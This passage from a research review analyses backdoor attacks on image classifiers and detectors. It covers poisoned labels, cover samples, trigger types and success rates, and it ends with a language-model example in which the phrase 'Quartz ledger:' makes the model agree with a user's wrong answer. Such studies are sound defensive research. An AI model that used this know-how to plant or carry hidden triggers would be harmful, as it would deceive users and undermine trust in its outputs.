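Besides responding to the trigger without the attribute, the model may respond to the attribute without the trigger. The training data includes rainy pictures with the target label, so Ma and colleagues need to check whether the model has learned to respond to the rain itself. In the traffic-sign test, the model assigned 2.5% of rainy pictures without the trigger to the target class. The rain could also be described as half of a two-part trigger, which would make the rule all-to-one.

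### Counting the rules

For a classifier with ten classes, it is possible to count the rules that depend only on the true class:

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 10 | One for each target |
| One-to-one | 90 | 10 sources × 9 targets |
| One or more sources, one shared target | 5,110 | 10 targets × (2⁹ − 1) sets of sources |
| All-to-all, with every class changed | 1,334,961 | Rearrangements of ten classes that leave none in place |
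| Any map from classes to classes except the identity | 9,999,999,999 | 10¹⁰ − 1 |

The 5,110 rules with a shared target include all the one-to-one and all-to-one rules. The last row includes every rule above it. Each of the ten classes can have any of ten outputs, which gives 10¹⁰ maps. One of these is the identity, which leaves every class unchanged and so describes no backdoor.

The last row also gives the number of X2X attacks for a given trigger. Each class is paired with one of nine targets or with none, which again gives ten options per class, and the attacker has to include at least one pair. Leaving a class without a target has the same effect as setting c(y) = y, provided that the model classifies triggered images of that class correctly.

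Attributes further increase the number of possible rules. A yes-or-no attribute such as black paper divides the ten classes into twenty groups, and if the attacker can set an output for each group, there are 10²⁰ − 1 rules. This count excludes untargeted rules, which allow several outputs for one class.

These calculations don't involve T, so they would be the same for a white square, a Hello Kitty blend or a warp. This supports separate description, the weakest reading of the separation claim, but not realisability. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 one-to-one attacks on digits and the next-digit attack. That is a large experiment by the standards of the field, but it covers only 91 of nearly ten billion rules.

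### How training labels express a rule

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes software for producing backdoored models for research. Its design shows the role of the training labels clearly. One part generates the images, with and without triggers, and a separate "experiment" file lists each image with its true label, the label to use in training, and whether it carries the trigger. The table below lists eight handwritten digits, all marked with the bright pixel. Each of the last three columns gives the training labels for a different rule.

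| Marked image | True class | Every digit becomes 0 | Every digit becomes the next | Only 7s become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| F | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| H | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the last column, six of the eight images keep their true labels. Only these cover samples distinguish the rule "only 7s become 0" from "every digit becomes 0". Without them, the attacker would have just images E and F, two marked 7s with the label 0, which fit both rules. In fact, they fit all 10⁹ maps that send 7 to 0, since each of the other nine classes could have any of the ten outputs.

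The cover samples reduce the possibilities to 1,000. The eight images include no 1, 4 or 6, so the labels do not determine the outputs for those classes. The same is true of the other two columns. A person would guess that a marked 4 should become 5 under the next-digit rule, but no label in the table specifies this, and the network might generalise differently.

Under an attribute-conditioned rule, images E and F could need different labels. Suppose E were on black paper and F on white, and the rule turned only marked digits on black paper into 0. E would then get the label 0 and F the label 7, making F a cover sample from the same class as E, which responds to the trigger.

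In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested what a network does without cover samples. Using photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, they pasted a small box onto 200 images from a single class, gave those images a fixed target label, and added them to the training data. The trained network assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The training data did not show how to label triggered images from the other classes, and the network often gave them the target label too.

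Adding more images from the same class had only a modest effect. With 2,000 altered images, the share across all classes was 67.1% when the images came from one class and 95.8% when they came from ten. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images, as one would expect if the network has to learn from the labels where the rule applies.

Tang and colleagues then added triggered images from other classes with their true labels. With the fewest of these cover samples they tried, the network gave the target label to 12.1% of triggered images from outside the source class, and with more it did so for about 5%. It still gave the target label to at least 96% of triggered images from the source class. The two experiments used different numbers of altered images, and the earlier figures include the source class itself, but with 43 classes these differences are too small to explain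 a drop from more than half to about 5%. The network followed the intended rule only approximately, since about 5% of triggered images from outside the source class still got the target label.

Given these results, some of the 90 networks from the one-to-one attacks in *BadNets* may have followed a rule closer to all-to-one. Gu and colleagues report how often a marked digit i was classified as the chosen digit j, but they give no separate figure for marked images of the other eight digits. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published numbers whether this happened.

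Cover samples resemble the correctly labelled images that Nguyen and Tran use to make their models ignore other warping fields. Those images carry warps similar to the trigger, so the network learns from them which warp is the trigger, but not which classes should respond to it. Cover samples carry the exact trigger, so the network learns from them on which inputs the trigger has no effect.

In a clean-label attack, the training labels do not show the behaviour rule, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Nguyen and Tran describe this as the case where c(y) = y, which is true of the altered training images. As a rule for the finished model, however, it would mean that the trigger never changes the output. The attacker wants an all-to-one rule, and relies on the network to extend what it learns from marked images of the target class to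 marked images of every other class.

### Conflicting names

Researchers have given these rules many names, and some of the names have several meanings:

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One source class goes to one target class (Popovic and colleagues; Xiang and colleagues) | One trigger goes with one target class (*T-Backdoor*) |
| Single-target | One source class goes to one target class (Gu and colleagues) | One trigger has one target, whatever the source class (*T-Backdoor*) |
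| Sample-specific | The trigger's pattern varies with the image | The trigger works only on images from chosen classes (*T-Backdoor*) |

Wang and colleagues use "one-to-one" in a third sense, for random assignments in which every class has its own target, which is a form of all-to-all. "Sample-specific" is the most confusing term in the table because it can describe either the trigger or the behaviour rule. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses it only for triggers and separately divides attacks into source-specific and source-agnostic.

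Some classifications go wrong because they merge the activation condition with the target function. Gao and colleagues call an attack class-agnostic if the trigger's effect is independent of the source class, and class-specific if it depends on it. The next-digit rule fits neither category well because every class responds to the trigger, but the output depends on the class. Karayalçin and colleagues describe a targeted attack as one that makes the model predict a specific class, but the next-digit rule has no single target class. Gu and colleagues' description fits the rule better. They call an attack targeted if the attacker specifies the output precisely, and their example is a trigger that swaps two labels.

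Other definitions assume a particular rule. In *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) define a backdoored model as one that gives the same output R for every triggered input. Only an all-to-one attack meets this definition. Yet the chapter later discusses source-specific attacks (which it calls "partial backdoors"), where most triggered inputs should not produce R.

Whether a backdoor is source-specific depends on the model's outputs for triggered images of every class, including classes whose images the attacker never altered. *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on image models that route parts of a picture to different subnetworks, instead calls an attack source-specific if the altered training images come from one chosen class and source-agnostic if they come from arbitrary classes. *SoK* also bases the division on which samples the attacker poisons. This approach can misclassify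 a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment, all 200 altered images came from one class, so the attack would count as source-specific, but the resulting network gave the target label to more than half of the triggered images from all classes.

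## Experiments that keep the trigger and change the behaviour

The most direct tests of the separation claim keep the trigger, the images and the network's architecture the same and change only the labels on the triggered training images. If clean accuracy or attack success then changes, the change in labels is the likely cause.

Six studies of image classifiers keep the trigger and change the behaviour, or keep the rule and change the trigger. Five are *BadNets* by Gu and colleagues, Nguyen and Tran's warping and input-aware papers, Ma and colleagues' paper on attribute-conditioned rules, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*. In the sixth, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) backdoored classifiers to test a way of repairing them.

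The table sorts the experiments by trigger and rule, and the filled cells name the main image collections. "Reasoning tasks" are four tasks in which the model's answer must follow logical or arithmetic rules. A reflection trigger adds a faint second image to the picture, like a reflection in a pane of glass.

| Trigger | One source class | All-to-one | All-to-all | Any wrong answer | Attribute-conditioned |
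|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Digits, US signs | CIFAR-10, reasoning tasks | Digits, CIFAR-10 | US signs, reasoning tasks | Digits, German signs, faces |
| Blend | Empty | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | Empty | Empty |
| Warp | Empty | Digits, CIFAR-10, German signs, faces, reasoning tasks | Digits, CIFAR-10, German signs, faces | Reasoning tasks | German signs |
| Reflection | Empty | Reasoning tasks | Empty | Reasoning tasks | German signs |
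| Input-aware | Empty | Digits, CIFAR-10, German signs | Digits, CIFAR-10, German signs | Empty | Empty |

Nine of the 25 cells are empty because none of the six studies tests those pairs, though other researchers may have. Four of the nine are in the first column, since patches are the only trigger these studies combine with a rule limited to one source class. None of the six studies uses an encoder that hides a string in the picture, so the table has no row for that trigger.

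### Patches on digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues trained 90 one-to-one digit networks with the corner pixel. The least successful was meant to turn every marked 1 into a 5, and it failed on 0.09% of marked 1s, about one in 1,100. None of the 90 had an error rate on clean images more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network.

The next-digit rule failed on 0.56% of marked digits, about six times the worst one-to-one failure rate but only about 56 of the 10,000 test images. The error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% for the network trained without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained next-digit networks with each of two triggers, a single pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, but don't say which produced these figures.

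Some of the attacks needed changes to the training settings before the training error would converge, and the paper doesn't list which ones. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn any of the 91 rules triggered by a mark in the corner, but not that they are all equally easy to learn.

Two networks trained to classify US traffic signs had backdoors triggered by the same yellow square. The first was trained to classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and did so for 90.3% of them. In the second network's training data, each marked image had a random wrong label. That network classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the first network, 86.4% for the second and 90.0% for the one without a backdoor.

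The second rule's higher figure (98.7% against 90.3%) does not show that it worked better, because the first rule counts only one answer as a success, while the second counts any wrong answer, including the errors that a network without the backdoor already makes on 18% of marked signs. Still, the same sticker clearly produced two quite different behaviours, and the backdoors reduced clean accuracy by less than four points.

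### Warps and input-aware triggers

Nguyen and Tran made the cleanest comparison of two rules. They trained warping attacks with a single fixed target, then repeated the training with the same settings and changed only the target label, to the class after each image's own. They had done the same a year earlier with their input-aware trigger. All figures are percentages:

| Trigger | Images | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | Attack success, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Attack success, all-to-all |
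|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Digits | 99.52 | 99.86 | 99.44 | 95.90 |
| Warp | CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 94.43 | 93.36 |
| Warp | German signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 99.39 | 98.31 |
| Warp | Faces | 78.99 | 99.33 | 78.73 | 78.58 |
| Input-aware | Digits | 99.54 | 99.54 | 99.46 | 98.47 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 94.49 | 93.16 |
| Input-aware | German signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 98.93 | 98.13 |

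The face pictures come from the CelebA dataset. Nguyen and Tran sorted them into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no features: heavy makeup, a smile and a slightly open mouth. Clean accuracy is below 80% under both rules because the classes are hard to tell apart.

In every row, changing the rule moved clean accuracy by less than half a point and lowered attack success. The drop in attack success ranged from 0.5 points for warped traffic signs to 20.8 points for warped faces.

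The choice of warping field probably doesn't explain the drop. Across Nguyen and Tran's eight CIFAR-10 models with different fields, attack success averaged 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, whereas it fell by 6.2 points when the rule changed. Attack success with the input-aware trigger also fell by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, though that trigger may itself have changed with the rule. The drop was almost the same for two very different triggers, which suggests that the change of rule caused it.

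### Why all-to-all success follows clean accuracy

In both papers, Nguyen and Tran attribute the drop to the target now varying from input to input. Their figures suggest a more specific explanation that they don't give, which is that an all-to-all network still has to recognise the true class.

Suppose a network detects the trigger in every triggered image and recognises the digit as accurately as it does in clean images. Under the always-0 rule, it can output 0 whatever the digit is, so mistaking a 3 for an 8 does not harm the attack. Under the next-digit rule, the same mistake makes it output 9 instead of 4, and the attack fails. The success rate of the next-digit attack would therefore equal the network's accuracy on clean images.

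If the network notices the trigger in only a share d of triggered images, and its clean accuracy is a, then

all-to-all success ≈ d × a

This assumes that missing the trigger and misreading the class are independent. It also ignores errors that give the attacker's answer by accident, such as when a network misses the trigger on a 3 and misreads the 3 as a 4. The attack's success rate therefore tends towards clean accuracy but can exceed it.

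In six of the seven rows, all-to-all attack success was within 1.4 points of clean accuracy. On faces, for example, attack success was 78.58% and clean accuracy was 78.73%. The exception was the warp on digits, where attack success was 95.90% and clean accuracy was 99.44%.

A stronger test would lower a network's clean accuracy without retraining it and see whether attack success falls too. Nguyen and Tran happened to run such a test while checking whether simple image processing would disable their input-aware attack. They blurred the CIFAR-10 test pictures or reduced the number of colour levels, then measured clean accuracy and attack success again:

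| Processing | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | Attack success, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Attack success, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65 | 99.32 | 94.49 | 93.16 |
| Light blur | 69.30 | 99.61 | 68.37 | 66.63 |
| Heavy blur | 35.24 | 99.67 | 34.76 | 35.29 |
| 3-bit colour | 85.81 | 98.76 | 86.56 | 85.38 |
| 1-bit colour | 22.87 | 89.94 | 28.22 | 25.18 |

Blur barely weakened the all-to-one attack. Under heavy blur, the network classified only about a third of clean pictures correctly but still gave the target label to 99.67% of triggered ones. All-to-all success fell with clean accuracy, staying within about three percentage points of it. Nguyen and Tran don't report how many blurred pictures without a trigger were assigned to the target class. If blur alone pushes pictures into that class, the all-to-one figures overstate how well the trigger survived. This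 is less of a problem for the all-to-all figures because their targets are spread over all ten classes.

Gu and colleagues' per-digit errors for their next-digit network support the same conclusion. The network misread 0.99% of clean 9s and failed to output the next digit for 0.99% of marked 9s, the highest error rate for any digit in both cases. For 6s, both figures were 0.73%. Across the ten digits, the two error rates have a correlation of about 0.74. However, with roughly 1,000 test images per digit, each percentage represents between one and about ten images, so a few unusual images could change the correlation.

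An honest network misread 1.19% of clean 9s, but the one-to-one networks meant to turn marked 9s into another digit failed on at most 0.09% of them. These networks must have given the attacker's label even to some 9s that a network would normally misread. This would be natural if they had learned to respond to the pixel on many digits, not only 9s. The missing cover samples had already raised the suspicion that some of these networks follow a rule closer to all-to-one, and this result strengthens it. It isn't proof, because a network might respond only to marked digits that look roughly like a 9.

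#### Other explanations for the drop

An all-to-all network also gets fewer training examples for each target label. If the attacker alters 5,000 training pictures, an all-to-one network gets 5,000 examples of the same target label, while an all-to-all network with ten classes gets about 500 of each. This shortage may cause the drop.

The warping results don't support that explanation. Nguyen and Tran applied the trigger to about a tenth of the training pictures in each collection, or roughly 90 triggered pictures per class for the German signs, 500 for CIFAR-10, 600 for the digits and 2,500 for the faces. The drop was smallest for the signs, which had the fewest triggered pictures per class, and largest for the faces, which had the most. Clean accuracy predicts the size of the drop much better.

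A shortage of examples may still matter in other set-ups. Li and colleagues tested all-to-all attacks only on CIFAR-10 because, they said, their five other image collections had too few images per class for such attacks to succeed. Yet Nguyen and Tran reached 98% on one of those five, the set of German signs. This is probably because their attacker controls the whole training process, whereas Li and colleagues' attacker only adds altered images to the training data. Whether a rule works with a given trigger can therefore depend on the attacker's access as well as on the trigger and the rule.

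The failures on the warped digits may have happened because the network did not detect the trigger. By the formula, a success rate of 95.90% and a clean accuracy of 99.44% imply that it detected about 96% of the triggers. Nguyen and Tran also tested digits with other random warps, which the network should classify normally. The all-to-all network classified 94.34% of these correctly, compared with 98.20% for the all-to-one network, so it seems to have had trouble distinguishing the trigger from similar warps. It is unclear why the next-digit rule would make this harder, since the all-to-one network responded to 99.86% of the triggered digits.

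### Changing which inputs respond

The comparisons so far mostly change the target function. Ma and colleagues changed the activation condition instead. On photographs of 200 celebrities, they used a white square as the trigger and made it depend on one of three attributes: a smile, an open mouth or eyeglasses. They ran each attack twice, first with an attacker who can only alter training data and then with one who controls the training:

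| Attribute | Attack success, data only | Wrong responses, data only | Attack success, full control | Wrong responses, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| Open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

"Wrong responses" are triggered faces that lack the attribute but that the network still assigned to the target person. When the attacker could only alter the training data, eyeglasses worked best. Ma and colleagues suggest that a network learns to recognise eyeglasses more easily because they sit in the middle of the face. But when the attacker had full control of training, eyeglasses had the lowest success rate of the three attributes, though all three rates were close. An activation condition that looks harder under one training method may therefore not be harder under another.

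A more basic problem is that some attributes are hard for the network to recognise. In a test on photographs of skin conditions, Ma and colleagues made the trigger's effect depend on whether the patient was under 55, which is hard to judge from a patch of skin. Attack success was only 75.9%, and 16.3% of triggered pictures of older patients also got the target label. When they trained the network to predict age as well as the diagnosis, success rose to 90.8% and wrong responses fell to 7.6%, so the difficulty lay largely in recognising age. As in the all-to-all case, where the network has to recognise the class, a rule can work only as well as the network can recognise the features it depends on.

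Ma and colleagues also combined an attribute with a restriction on classes. On the German traffic signs, the trigger worked only in rain and only on signs from n of the 43 classes, and they varied n from 1 to 43. Clean accuracy didn't fall for any value of n, and the network rarely responded to triggered signs from other classes. Attack success was lowest when n was very small, though still above 85%, and it levelled off after a slight increase in n. Their explanation is that when n is small, the many cover samples from the other classes partly suppress the backdoor. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a patch also worked with either one source class or all of them, so there is fairly good evidence that the activation condition can vary, at least for patches.

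### Keeping the rule and changing the trigger

Ma and colleagues ran the converse experiment, keeping one rain-dependent rule and changing the trigger between a white square, a warp and a reflection. Their results support rough but not precise equality between the triggers, because they publish the values only as a chart.

*BadNets* also tested a rule that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, using stickers as triggers. Gu and colleagues report a success rate of 90.3% with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The stickers differed more in how much accuracy the networks lost on ordinary speed-limit signs. A network without a backdoor recognised 88.3% of these signs, compared with 82.9% for the network trained with the square, 84.7% for the flower and 76.3% for the bomb. Most of this loss does not show in the overall averages. Since Gu and colleagues report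 only one network for each sticker, the larger loss with the bomb might come from the sticker itself or from chance in training.

Li and colleagues come closest to filling a whole grid. On CIFAR-10 they used eight triggers:

- a random patch of 3 by 3 pixels;
- a single altered pixel;
- a faint chessboard pattern;
- two nearly invisible patterns from an optimisation procedure;
- a warp;
- a Hello Kitty blend;
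- a pattern of stripes from a sine wave.

They trained 80 classifiers, using each trigger with both an all-to-one and a next-class rule and making five versions of each combination of trigger and rule. They report high clean accuracy and high attack success for every trigger under both rules. This is the best evidence in the six studies that an attacker can freely combine common triggers with these two rules. The study is also the only one of the six that covers the two blending cells of the grid.

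*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) adds four harder tasks. In two, the model sees a handwritten digit, receives a second number as plain data, and must give their sum or product. In the third, it must identify a piece of clothing that is compatible with a second item, and in the fourth, it must choose driving actions from a picture of a road. The study mainly concerns models that contain explicit logical rules, but the relevant models here are the ordinary neural networks it tests for comparison. The triggers are a patch, a warp, a reflection, and a change to the picture's frequencies that spreads a faint pattern over the image.

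Each trigger appears in a targeted form with one fixed output, which the researchers repeated for several different outputs, and in an untargeted form. For the untargeted form the altered training labels moved one place along the list of outputs, as in an all-to-all attack, but any wrong answer counted as a success. The targeted figures below are averages over the outputs tested:

| Task | Trigger | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
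|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Patch | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Addition | Warp | 85.8% | 55.6% |
| Addition | Reflection | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Multiplication | Patch | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| Multiplication | Warp | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Multiplication | Reflection | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Clothing | Patch | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | Warp | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Clothing | Reflection | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Clothing | Frequency | 69.1% | 30.2% |
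| Driving | Patch | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Driving | Warp | 49.7% | 44.1% |
| Driving | Reflection | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| Driving | Frequency | 90.4% | 85.1% |

The table omits the frequency trigger for addition and multiplication because it failed on those tasks under every rule, though it worked for plain digit recognition. The warp was also weak on the driving task under every rule, about half as successful as the patch. In these cases the trigger and the task mattered more than the behaviour.

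The untargeted column can't be compared directly with Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all results. They counted only the next class as a success and included images the network would have misread without the trigger. The 2026 study counts any wrong answer and scores only images the network classified correctly without the trigger. Both choices should favour the untargeted form, and the second removes most of the effect of those misreadings. Yet untargeted success was lower in 12 of the 14 rows, so a shifting target is probably difficult for reasons beyond recognising the true class. To shift the answer to an addition by one, for example, a network has to take account of both the digit and the second number.

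The study repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and the spread shows how unreliable a result from a single network can be. For the patch in the multiplication task, success for one target averaged 80.1% with a standard deviation of 39.5 points, almost exactly what four nearly perfect attacks and one complete failure would give. For another target, the average was 59.9% with a standard deviation of 48.9 points, as three successes and two failures would give. An experimenter who trained only one network per pair could have mistaken a failure for evidence that the trigger and behaviour were incompatible. The warp's results for untargeted addition also varied widely, averaging 55.6% with a standard deviation of 24.2 points.

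### One trigger with several goals in object detection

An object detector returns a box and a label for each object it finds in a picture, so a backdoor can do more than change one label. Ma and colleagues, for instance, trained a detector to overlook anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt in the rain, and the attack worked in 87% of test images.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, tested four triggers with six goals each, using a detector called DETR and a large collection of everyday photographs. The goals are two forms each of misclassifying objects, generating objects that aren't there and making objects disappear. One trigger was a patch, another a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole photograph at a weight of 0.5, and the third a pattern of stripes over the whole photograph. For their own attack they used pictures of a mug from several angles, inserted at different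 sizes and places during training. The success rates, with the paper's abbreviations for the goals, were:

| Goal | Patch | Blend | Stripes | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification (GMA) | 85.2% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 84.7% |
| Misclassification (UMA) | 84.8% | 48.9% | 51.3% | 83.1% |
| Generation (OGA) | 100% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 100% |
| Generation (UGA) | 100% | 75.1% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| Disappearance (ODA) | 96.7% | 99.0% | 66.1% | 97.7% |
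| Disappearance (TDA) | 99.6% | 31.5% | 17.2% | 99.8% |

The patch and the mug achieved every goal at least 83% of the time. The blend's success rate ranged from 31.5% for one disappearance goal to 99.0% for the other.

A gap between two goals counts against the separation claim if its size or direction depends on the trigger. A gap alone is not enough, because one behaviour may be harder than another for every trigger, as all-to-all was harder than all-to-one with both the warp and the input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10. In the detection results, however, moving from the first disappearance goal to the second raised success by 2.9 points with the patch and lowered it by 67.5 points with the blend. An attacker could therefore use either trigger for the first goal but would have good reason to avoid the blend for the second.

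The amount of altered training data doesn't explain this, because Liu and colleagues altered 70% of the training images for both disappearance goals. They altered 30% for misclassification goals, which complicates comparisons between the two groups. A stricter definition of success for one goal can't be the cause either, since the definition is the same for the patch and the blend. A failed training run could still be the cause, because Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. That is less likely because the stripes also did much worse on the second goal, at 17.2% against 66.1%.

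The backdoor's effect on normal performance also depended on both the trigger and the goal. Liu and colleagues measure performance with mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector locates and labels objects. The clean detector scored 72.2. With the stripes, the score was 71.2 for one misclassification goal but 54.8 for the first disappearance goal. With the patch, it stayed between 69.3 and 72.4 for all six goals.

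Changing only the target class had little effect on the success rate. When Liu and colleagues used a mug as the trigger to make the detector label every object as a person, a bottle or a motorbike, the success rates were 84.7%, 87.4% and 86.3%. The rates differed widely only when the kind of behaviour changed, and mainly with the two triggers that cover the whole picture.

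## How a network connects a trigger to a response

An attacker who switches from the always-0 rule to the next-digit rule changes only the labels on the marked training images. Training then has to find weights that link the same pixel to different outputs. Gu and colleagues explain how this could work by imagining a system of three networks. A task network classifies digits normally. An attacker's network is a copy of it with different labels, so it outputs 4 for a 3. A detector checks for the bright pixel, and the system returns the attacker's label if the pixel is there and the ordinary label otherwise.

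Let g(x) be the output of the task network and h(x) that of the attacker's network, and let d(x) be 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. The system computes

f(x) = (1 − d(x)) g(x) + d(x) h(x)

For a clean 3, d(x) = 0 and the output is 3, while for a marked 3, d(x) = 1 and the output is 4. For the always-0 rule, the attacker replaces h with a network that outputs 0 for everything and leaves g and d unchanged. If only marked 7s should become 0, h outputs 0 for 7s and the correct label for every other digit. An attribute-conditioned rule needs an h that can also recognise the attribute. If the trigger changes from a pixel to a warp, the attacker must build a new detector but can keep the same h as long as it still works on the altered pictures.

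This system is built to keep the trigger and the rule separate. But the attacker can't install it, because the user fixes the network's architecture. Gu and colleagues therefore ask whether the ordinary network can imitate the larger one. Their success rates show that it can produce the same outputs, but not that it has the same parts. It might instead learn a separate combined pattern for each class, such as "7 with a bright corner", and never represent the pixel on its own. Changing the rule could then alter the whole network.

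Evidence from inside trained networks can help decide between these possibilities. If a network has a separate detector, some part of it should respond to the trigger whatever else the picture shows. Activating that part when the network processes a clean picture should produce the attacker's output, and the same signal should be able to have a different effect if the later layers are different.

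The attacker's network need not be a full copy, since for the next-digit rule a network could classify the digit once and then shift the answer. *BadNets* also includes a similar but simpler diagram, in which one network classifies, another detects the trigger, and a final layer merges their outputs.

### Filters and neurons in image classifiers

The digit classifier is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides 16 small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Gu and colleagues plotted these filters for two next-digit networks, one triggered by the single pixel and one by the small pattern of pixels. In both networks, some filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. Gu and colleagues judged this from the plots and didn't remove the filters to see whether the backdoor stopped working. They also didn't plot the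 filters of the one-to-one networks, which would have shown whether the same pixel produces similar filters under a different rule.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. But they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present. The average activity of the other neurons was the same with and without it. The network seems to represent the sign and the sticker separately in this layer, and later layers combine the two into a label.

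That is close to the imagined system, but the plot comes from a network trained to give random wrong labels. For each sticker, Gu and colleagues also trained a network to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The paper doesn't include a plot of the same neurons under that rule, which would have directly tested whether the detector depends on the behaviour.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to changing the response while keeping the detector. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored US network and trained new final layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The sticker neurons still activated when a Swedish sign carried the sticker. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A network built the same way from a US network without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

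The detector therefore remained after the layers that produced the original response had been replaced. Nobody had chosen a new response, so the errors probably came from weights that retraining never adjusted. If the sticker neurons are inactive on clean signs, training on clean signs leaves the weights leading out of them near their random starting values. The neurons also have a causal effect. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by 20, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell only to 68.3%. One detector can therefore have different effects depending on the layers after it, although the second effect here was accidental damage, not a behaviour specified by an attacker.

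### Trigger directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square pieces and represents each piece by a vector called a token. Its layers move information between the tokens and update them. Many of these networks have an extra token, named CLS, which gathers information about the whole picture and determines the label.

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for triggers in these vectors. They took pairs of pictures that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in the network's internal values:

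r = average of [a(T(x)) − a(x)]

Here a(x) stands for the values at one layer when the network processes picture x. The subtraction removes most of what the two pictures share, leaving a "backdoor direction" r. The researchers calculated r once for the CLS token alone and once for all tokens together.

To test whether this direction matters, they intervened on 33 backdoored networks with attack success of at least 90%. When they added r to all tokens of clean pictures, the networks assigned an average of 93.7% of the pictures to the target class. Subtracting r from triggered pictures raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. Changing only the CLS token had weaker effects. Adding r then sent 67.6% of clean pictures to the target class, and subtracting it raised the share of triggered pictures classified correctly to only 21.3%.

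They then edited the weights so that the layers could no longer write anything along r. Each relevant weight matrix W became

W − r rᵀ W

with r scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a blend on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where the backdoor survived the edit.

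After this edit, the networks gave the correct label to 64.7% of the triggered pictures, so they could evidently still recognise the true class, even though an all-to-one backdoor does not need it. Karayalçin and colleagues also made tiny changes to triggered pictures, calculated to overturn the network's answer, and 20% to 50% of the pictures went back to their original class. In the later layers, these changes pushed the internal values in roughly the opposite direction to r. The ordinary classification seems to continue even when the network gives the attacker's answer, as it would in the three-network system.

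#### Differences between trigger families

Where the signal appeared varied with the trigger. For patches and blends, the direction calculated over all tokens already worked in the earliest layers, before the network had combined the trigger's parts. A Hello Kitty blend puts an ear in one square and a whisker in another, so the network has to recognise different things in different places. For warps and some other faint triggers, including the encoder that hides a string, the signal reached the CLS token in earlier layers than for patches and blends. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect these small disturbances in each square separately.

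The same attack behaved similarly across image datasets and different proportions of altered training images. The contrast between patches and warps also appeared in two other transformer designs. So the detector fairly clearly depends on the trigger family, as expected from the imagined system.

The study does not establish whether the detector is independent of the behaviour, because every network in it had a single fixed target class. In such an all-to-one network, the direction r could represent "the trigger is present", "output the target class", or a mixture, and there is no way to tell these apart. Next-class networks, which the study did not include, could distinguish them. In those networks, adding a pure trigger signal to a clean picture should produce the class after that picture's own, so the result would differ from one picture to the next.

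One result from Karayalçin and colleagues suggests that the detector and the response are not separate parts of the network, at least for warps. They compared the weights of the early layers with the vectors that the final layer uses to score each class. In networks with a warping trigger, the early weights lined up unusually strongly with the vector for the target class. This happened less consistently with the hidden string, and there was no clear sign of it with one of the patch triggers. A warp may therefore push the network towards the target class almost as soon as the network detects it. If so, an attacker who changed the target would also change the early layers.

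### Trigger phrases in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A backdoor trigger in a language model is usually a phrase, and the response can be a whole text instead of a label. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities, where users often suggest an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally corrects them and answers Lima, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the answer is Quito.

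The attacker's output here depends on what the user suggested, so the target function has to take the whole prompt as input. The training data also included phrases similar to the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers. These phrases serve the same purpose as the harmless warps in Nguyen and Tran's training data.

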